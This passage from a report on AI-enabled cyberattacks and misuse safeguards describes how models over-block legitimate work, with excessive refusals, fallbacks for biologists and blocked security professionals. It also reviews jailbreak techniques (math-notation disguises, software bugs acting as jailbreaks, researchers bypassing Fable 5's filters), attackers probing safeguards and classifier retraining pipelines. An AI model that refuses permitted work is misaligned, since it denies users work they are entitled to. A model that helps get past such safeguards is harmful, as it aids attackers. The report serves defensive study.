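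### New abilities or more speed and scale?

The sources seem to disagree about whether AI gives attackers new abilities or mainly lets them work faster and on a larger scale. Separate grades help with this question. Part of the disagreement is about the word "new", since a method may be new to the world or only to a person who previously lacked the skill to use it.

In 2025, AI companies reported that their models mostly helped attackers work faster. OpenAI said in October that it had found no evidence that its models gave attackers new offensive capabilities. It said the models had refused openly malicious requests, and that what attackers did get was available from public sources. This is good evidence about the conversations OpenAI examined, but weaker evidence about attackers it hadn't caught.

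Laboratory tests that year gave more reason for concern, though in a different field. Bengio and colleagues report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind strengthened their safeguards because they couldn't rule out that new models might help someone create biological weapons. These precautions don't contradict OpenAI's finding about hackers, which described what investigators had seen people do, not what a model might do.

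In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reached a similar conclusion to OpenAI's. State-backed hackers were using AI to research targets, write phishing messages and develop malware more productively, but Google hadn't seen them achieve "breakthrough capabilities". By November, its analysts had found exploit_agent, which automated an attack, from analysing a software update to breaking into websites. The February assessment may have been right when Google published it but out of date by November.

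Forum research supports the view that AI mainly increases scale, at least for ordinary cybercriminals. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) draws on a collection of more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels. Beginners got little from AI coding tools because they could already copy ready-made scripts. Skilled members used AI for routine programming and checking errors. AI mainly disrupted work that criminals had already automated, such as running social media bots, manipulating search results and some romance scams.

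The researchers think this is partly because new members of these forums want friends and status as well as technical knowledge, and a chatbot is a poor substitute for a community. They also found encouraging signs that models' safeguards were limiting some kinds of abuse. The forum listings that Lin and colleagues found show that advice for beginners exists, but not whether many beginners benefit from it.

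Hughes and colleagues deliberately left states and serious organised crime out of their forum study, which appeared in March 2026, before many of the operations in Anthropic's September report had come to light. Anthropic reported the most notable operations it had found, while Hughes and colleagues were interested in what was common. Most beginners may well gain little from AI while a few capable attackers gain a great deal.

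Anthropic concludes that the economics of attacks have changed more than the techniques. None of its cases depended on an entirely novel method, but individuals could now do work that previously required a team. This amounts to a new ability for someone who could never have assembled a team, even if defenders are familiar with every step.

In one of Anthropic's cases, the hacktivist used Claude to develop an attack on a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, a popular program for running websites. The attack worked on at least four victims' sites. In another, one of the Hunan group's automated searches for unknown flaws produced more than a dozen possible finds in network equipment in a month. Hughes and colleagues note that the criminal underground has rarely discovered new kinds of flaws, because it lacks the money and skills for research. That may change if AI can supply much of the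 skill.

These cases still don't show what the attackers could have done without AI. One student in the Hunan group had interned at a security company, and the hacktivist may already have been a good programmer. Some of the "possible" finds may not work. Anthropic doesn't name most of the affected products, so outsiders can't easily check.

In September 2026, OpenAI's tests showed that GPT-6 Astra could find and exploit previously unknown flaws largely by itself. The tests didn't measure whether criminals could get past its safeguards or would choose to use it.

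The table gives one possible set of grades for these claims. Another analyst might move any of them by a step.

| Source | Claim | Grade | Reason for the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, October 2025 | Its models gave the hackers it caught nothing new | B2 | It had the conversations, but couldn't follow the attackers elsewhere |
| Google Threat Intelligence Group, February 2026 | State-backed hackers had made no breakthrough with AI | B3 | It could assess only the activity it had noticed |
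| Hughes and colleagues, March 2026 | Beginners on crime forums gained little from AI | B2 | The record is large, but people don't post about everything that works |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | One attacker could do work that had required a team | B2 | Its logs show the work, and Google later found similar automation |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | Attackers used Claude to find unknown flaws | B3 | Outsiders can't check most of the products |
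| OpenAI's tests, September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws | B2 | The tests measured the ability directly |

All the sources have the same letter grade, so grading only the sources would have helped little. The number grades also differ less than the headlines might suggest, because most of the claims are compatible. Real cases give the most support to claims of faster and cheaper attacks. Evidence for abilities new to the world comes mainly from laboratory tests and a few selected operations, and it became stronger during 2026.

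Real cases of misuse will tend to lag behind laboratory results as long as developers keep their strongest models away from attackers. Anthropic reports that one criminal tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model and failed each time. But Bengio and colleagues estimated in November 2025 that open-weight models were less than a year behind the leading closed ones. If that gap holds, people could run models with abilities like GPT-6 Astra's on their own computers by September 2027, and no developer would have logs of what they did.

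## From misuse evidence to better safeguards

After Anthropic banned the Russian-speaking operator who produced propaganda for a radio station in the Central African Republic, it built automated detection rules from his working habits. These rules may catch similar operations that nobody has reported yet.

### What a finding can change

Evidence that justifies one kind of change may be far too weak to justify another. Companies divide these decisions differently, but the table shows one plausible arrangement.

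| Change | Evidence it needs | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Policy line | How much a capability helps attackers compared with defenders | Policy staff, with advice from specialists |
| Training examples | Confirmed failures, plus similar harmless requests | Subject experts and engineers |
| Classifier or internal probe | Catch rate and false-positive rate on conversations it hasn't trained on | Engineers, using a release threshold |
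| Account rule | Traits that an operation's accounts share and few innocent users have | Investigators and enforcement staff |
| Product limit | Tests of what the model can do if other safeguards fail | Senior managers, sometimes under government pressure |
| Identity checks | Proof of who applicants are and what work they do | Reviewers, with government officials for the most sensitive access |

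Policy staff have to decide what to prohibit before engineers can train a classifier to detect it. For Fable 5, Anthropic sorted computer security work into four groups: prohibited, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign. Defenders regularly practise evading detection and copying data out of a network, but Anthropic prohibits both because they can do great harm and attackers often use them. In the study of 832 banned accounts, 84% had sought help with evading defences, which supports prohibiting it. But the riskiest and least risky accounts sought that help at about the same rate, so it is a poor way to identify the most dangerous users.

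Some limits have to change as other companies' models improve. Fable 5's classifiers are meant to block searches for software flaws that other widely available models can't find. If a competitor releases a widely available model that can find the same flaws, Anthropic has less reason to block those searches.

A classifier needs harmless training examples as well as harmful ones. If engineers train it only on requests for help running an illegal casino, it may learn to block every mention of gambling, including advice on quitting. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how staff rewrote the rules that define what the biology classifier should restrict. They asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, developed new training data from the rules and retrained the classifier.

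Engineers can also train a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity instead of its text. Sometimes they need to fix the surrounding software instead of training anything. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that bugs in that software can work as jailbreaks, however good the classifier is.

Account rules can make stolen access less useful. Under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), customers with the basic level of access have until 15 December to stop using API keys, and until then each key expires after seven days. Anthropic doesn't link this rule to a particular case, but the ShinyHunters affiliates used one stolen key for about three weeks, and with a seven-day limit they would have had to steal at least two more to keep their access that long.

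Product limits affect honest customers too. When Fable 5's biology classifier flags a request, the system passes it to Opus 5, which is less capable in biology. The user still gets some help, but the limit is only as strong as the weaker model and its safeguards. Opus 5 drafted the grant application about the smallpox family of viruses.

Identity checks let a developer relax a block for some people. Anthropic's verification programme has three tiers: Defense, Red Team and Specialized Access. Applicants describe their organisation and security work, and Anthropic aims to decide within seven business days. Individuals can get only Defense Access. For Specialized Access, Anthropic reviews every organisation together with the US government. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers, because they could pass the capabilities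 on or use them for something else. It prohibits some activities, such as extortion, in every tier.

### Anthropic's changes in June 2026

In June 2026, Guru and colleagues described how their study had shaped Anthropic's safeguards. The company was expanding its classifiers and probes to catch techniques typical of high-risk accounts, such as stealing stored passwords from a computer. It was also developing signals for multi-step autonomous work, such as an AI agent deciding where in a network to go next. On its most capable models, it had begun to block prohibited requests, such as writing ransomware, as they arrived. Riskier work that both attackers and defenders do now had to go through the verification programme.

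Detection aimed at high-risk techniques has to cover many of them. If each half of the study year had the same number of accounts, about 370 of the 832 accounts were at medium risk or above. Only 54 accounts used Claude to move between computers in a network, the strongest single marker of risk. A detector for that technique alone would have found at most 15% of the 370.

The risk score also draws on Anthropic's existing classifiers, which could make the approach partly circular. An account using techniques that those classifiers detect may score higher than an equally dangerous account using techniques they miss. New classifiers that target high-scoring techniques could then miss the same techniques as the old ones.

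Signals of autonomous work cover the part of the GTG-1002 espionage campaign that the MITRE framework couldn't describe. But honest programmers also leave AI agents running for hours, so autonomy is useful for detecting misuse only in combination with other evidence, such as what the agent is trying to reach.

Anthropic published no before-and-after measurement with these changes. A clean comparison would be hard to make because the changes didn't all start at the same time. Helton (2026), in *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, describes being blocked in April, two months before the study appeared. He had asked Claude Code for help with new settings in git, a tool programmers use to track changes to their code.

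The closest published figures concern other safeguards. The 99% block rate that Anthropic reported for Fable 5's repaired cyber safeguards covers only the technique in the Amazon report. In August, the retrained biology classifier reduced biology fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. That figure measures the burden on users, not how much misuse the classifier prevents. If 1,000 fallbacks had included 10 harmful requests, a cut to 150 would be the same 85% reduction whether the new classifier still caught all 10 or only five. Anthropic says it verified that the classifier would still generally trigger on harmful content, but doesn't report what share of it the classifier catches.

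The improvement is clearer over a longer period. Timm and colleagues report that the safeguards on Claude and GPT are much harder to break than those on earlier versions, apparently after more than a year of repeated changes. Red teaming may have contributed as much to this as evidence of actual misuse did.

To measure the effect on misuse, a developer could run its old and new detection tools over the same stored conversations and have staff review the cases where the tools' results differ.

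### Building tests from recorded attacks

Evidence of misuse can also help developers choose what to test before release. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa et al., 2025) describes how Google DeepMind did this with more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, which Google's threat investigators had catalogued from more than 20 countries.

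Using these records and databases of past attacks, the researchers chose seven typical attack chains, the sequences of steps that lead from early research to the final damage:

- phishing
- malware
- denial of service, which floods a site with traffic
- interception of other people's communications
- SQL injection, which slips commands into a website's database
- attacks on previously unknown flaws
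- cross-site scripting, which plants malicious code in web pages

Next they looked for the stages that take the most resources, since AI helps an attacker little by speeding up a step that already took few. Ten security experts at Google estimated what it would take to repeat 13 major attacks, such as Stuxnet and WannaCry, without AI. The researchers called a stage a bottleneck if it needed at least 10% of an attack's total resources.

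| Stage | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck | Average share of cost |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | 7 | 19.2% |
| Weaponisation (preparing malware or an exploit) | 9 | 35.9% |
| Delivery | 4 | 8.3% |
| Exploitation | 4 | 9.8% |
| Installation | 2 | 3.2% |
| Command and control | 3 | 6.4% |
| Final actions, such as stealing data | 5 | 17.6% |

If AI made weaponisation 90% cheaper, an attack with these average costs would become about a third cheaper overall. A 90% cut in installation costs would reduce the total by only 3%. After the cut to weaponisation, that stage would make up about 5% of the new total, and reconnaissance would become the largest expense at about 28%. Because the largest expense can change in this way, developers would need to repeat the analysis as models improve.

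Finally, the researchers selected 50 hacking challenges that tested skills needed at the costly stages. The challenges came from a private collection owned by the company Pattern Labs, which reduced the risk that a model had seen the answers in training. In each one, the model could use up to 30 commands to find a hidden piece of text.

Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 11 of the 50 tasks, including one of the 12 hard ones. It succeeded on 40% of the tasks that involved avoiding detection, but only 6% of those that involved exploiting flaws. It often mistyped commands or kept trying small variations on a generic approach. Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that the model couldn't give attackers breakthrough capabilities. They also noticed that existing tests did little to measure evasion, where the model had done comparatively well.

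Those scores are now out of date. By June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. That model and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra would probably solve most of the 50 challenges, so a new version of the test would need much harder ones.

The method is still useful, but it combines evidence about two groups. The 12,000 attempts show what people ask AI to do, while the cost estimates come from rare, very damaging attacks. The stages that would be expensive for a Google expert repeating Stuxnet may not be the ones that hold back an ordinary criminal.

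### Data from trust and safety experts

Attack chains are less useful for testing how a model handles hate speech or election lies, where the harm can depend on local slang and politics. Kelley and colleagues held six-hour workshops in Asia, Europe and North America with 43 experts on child safety, election integrity, hate and harassment, scams, and violent extremism. They propose that such experts define success in their own fields and supply "golden datasets", which are realistic examples with reliable labels.

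An anti-scam specialist, for example, might label 500 opening messages from romance scams and 500 from real dating conversations. Success could mean that a model refuses to run the scam but still helps a bank write a warning about it. Kelley and colleagues want tests to cover such defensive work, including advice for people being harassed.

The experts' answers also suggest that one general test won't be enough. In child safety, a test needs images that no system has seen before, because fingerprint databases can already identify the old ones. Scam specialists were already using AI against criminals who also used it, and expected the two sides to stay roughly balanced. Election specialists thought that attackers had the advantage well before generative AI.

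The proposal is sensible but untested. The workshops collected opinions, and the researchers didn't build a dataset to compare with the ones developers already use. Four of the five researchers work at Google, which would benefit from better data. Labels can become outdated when slang changes, and specialists may disagree about borderline posts. A developer that kept only the majority label would no longer know which posts were hard to judge.

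### How quickly a safeguard can change

*Rapid Response* (2024) tests how much a defence can learn from a handful of attacks. Its benchmark gives a defence a few successful examples of a jailbreak, then measures how often new attempts succeed. The strongest defence also improved the most when the researchers put more resources into generating similar examples.

Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, describe a commercial system that works this way. The Chinese security company Sangfor, where several of them work, sells a classifier that screens the traffic of other companies' AI systems. Once staff have confirmed a new threat and collected at least 30 examples of it, language models write about 4,000 training examples, half of them harmless. Another stage removes mislabelled examples and keeps all those that the current classifier gets wrong or classifies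 with low confidence. It also keeps some easier cases, so that the new version doesn't get worse at what the old one did well.

The system then retrains the classifier and tests it with a score called F1. If *P* is the share of flags that are right and *R* the share of harmful cases that the classifier catches, then

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

Sangfor multiplies the result by 100. The system releases the new version if it scores at least 95 on the new threat and loses no more than 5 points on any earlier one.

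An update takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of staff time, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the manual process. Between April and June 2026, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. It failed twice on the other, an attack in a language with little training data, and staff took over.

For requests for help with gambling, the original classifier caught 43% of harmful cases and wrongly flagged 18% of harmless ones. The updated version caught 99% and wrongly flagged 1.5%. But if only one request in 10,000 were harmful, fewer than one in 100 of the updated version's flags would be correct.

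The 16 hours also start only after someone notices the threat. Staff learn of new jailbreaks from customers, internal tests, papers and security forums. For unfamiliar subjects, the system looks for clusters of at least 30 unusual conversations, so it could miss a rare kind of misuse for months. Automatic approval would be faster, but Ming and colleagues keep the human check because it makes the system harder to poison. Without it, an attacker could flood the service with misleading examples and corrupt the classifier's training.

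How fast an update needs to be depends on the harm. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) notes that a month is too long if a jailbreak lets someone cause large-scale harm within days. A month may be fast enough against a novice who needs months to finish. Even 16 hours would have been too slow for the company whose cloud systems criminals took over in about three hours, although a quick update could have protected the next victim.

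Anthropic's published cases took longer. Anthropic restored Fable 5 about 18 days after suspending it, though that period included work with the government as well as retraining. Refining the biology classifier took several weeks. Anthropic proposes to start deploying temporary measures against the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it has confirmed a jailbreak's severity.

### Safeguards that fit past attackers

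A developer can respond quickly to every attack and still be badly prepared for the next one. The sixth threat in Ming and colleagues' main experiment disguised harmful requests as mathematical notation. The original classifier had an F1 score of 58 on these requests. Five rounds of updates for other threats raised the score only to 69, and training on the technique itself then raised it to 97.

Ming and colleagues also tested a rival system that learns only when a request looks unusual. It never adapted to two kinds of misinformation, because they looked like ordinary text.

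Good results on known tests can give false confidence in the same way. According to SC Media, Fable 5's safeguards blocked 100% of offensive cyber tasks in tests where nobody tried to evade them, but Amazon's researchers soon found a way past them. *Constitutional Classifiers++* warns that relying only on artificial tests can fit a classifier to a narrow set of cases, and recommends regular red teaming by people.

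Splitting the data by date would reveal the problem. A developer could train a classifier on misuse found between January and June, test it on misuse found between July and September, then repeat the test with an equally large training set drawn from all nine months. If the classifier caught 95% of new cases when trained on all nine months but only 60% of the later cases when trained on the first six, it would mostly have learned old attackers' habits. The test cases should include some that came from outside tips, since the developer's own tools may miss unfamiliar attacks.

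### Bans that push people out of sight

A ban removes an account the developer had learned to watch, and its owner may return in a form that is harder to recognise. In the case Anthropic linked to Alibaba, the traffic resumed through other accounts. Anthropic has also found influence operators hiding behind VPNs, foreign phone numbers and rotated accounts. One Russian-speaking criminal group switched to its victims' API keys as soon as it had stolen them. The group may have wanted free computing as much as concealment, so its case doesn't prove that bans drive people to steal keys.

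If detected misuse falls after a wave of bans, the banned users may have stopped, or the developer may have lost track of them. To find out which, the developer can follow their operations through evidence outside its own logs, such as fake social media accounts, malware servers and victims' reports. Suppose it bans 100 operations that have left such traces. Three months later, 55 are still active, and the developer has detected 15 of those using its service again. The other 40 may have moved to another company's model, returned undetected or carried on without AI.

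Next, the developer could search all its traffic for the 40 groups' habits, including traffic from established business customers whose keys the groups might have stolen. It could learn more by leaving some operations running for comparison, but then it would knowingly expose their victims to harm. Comparing two ways of banning would be safer. For instance, it could close some networks one account at a time and others all at once, and see which return more often.

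Attackers can also learn from visible blocks by probing the safeguard. For this reason, Anthropic launched one set of Fable 5's safeguards without telling users when they fired. Within days it reversed this decision and called it "the wrong tradeoff" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Users now get a notice each time, so Anthropic has to make the safeguards strong enough to withstand probing.

### Blocks that burden legitimate users

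Users complained about excessive blocking after several of Anthropic's 2026 releases. SC Media's *Anthropic's Opus 4.7 safeguards reportedly hinder legitimate use, sparking user complaints* describes a surge of false positives. When Fable 5 came out in June, Andrej Karpathy, a prominent researcher who had just joined Anthropic, called its safeguards "a little too trigger-happy", according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic acknowledged that many users found the safeguards too broad.

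Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* cites Anthropic's figure that requests fell back to a weaker model in under 5% of sessions. The rate probably varies widely between users. A novelist might never trigger a fallback, while a biologist could barely use the model at launch because Anthropic had intentionally blocked almost all biology queries. The safeguards may also still block approved security professionals from doing work that the verification programme allows.

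The experts who spoke to Kelley and colleagues worried that if a model avoids every topic related to children, child-safety specialists can't use it to find abuse and may turn to less secure open-weight models. Kelley and colleagues suggest that developers could offer these users specialised or tiered access.

Public complaints are a poor measure of the burden of wrongful blocks, because many people will just use another product. A developer could instead run its old and new classifiers on the same random sample of requests, without letting either affect the user. Specialists would then review the requests that only one classifier would have blocked. Verified users provide a useful second check, because wrongful blocks are easier to identify when the developer already knows who the users are and what they are allowed to do.

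Developers need similar checks when they repair the model itself. *PatchBench* (2026) contains confirmed cases in which a model gave harmful help. Researchers can try to remove each failure, then test related prompts for side effects.

A developer still has to decide how many harmless requests it will block to stop a harmful one. Blocking 100 harmless requests for each additional harmful one stopped may be worthwhile if the harmful requests are about nerve agents, but absurd if they are about spam.
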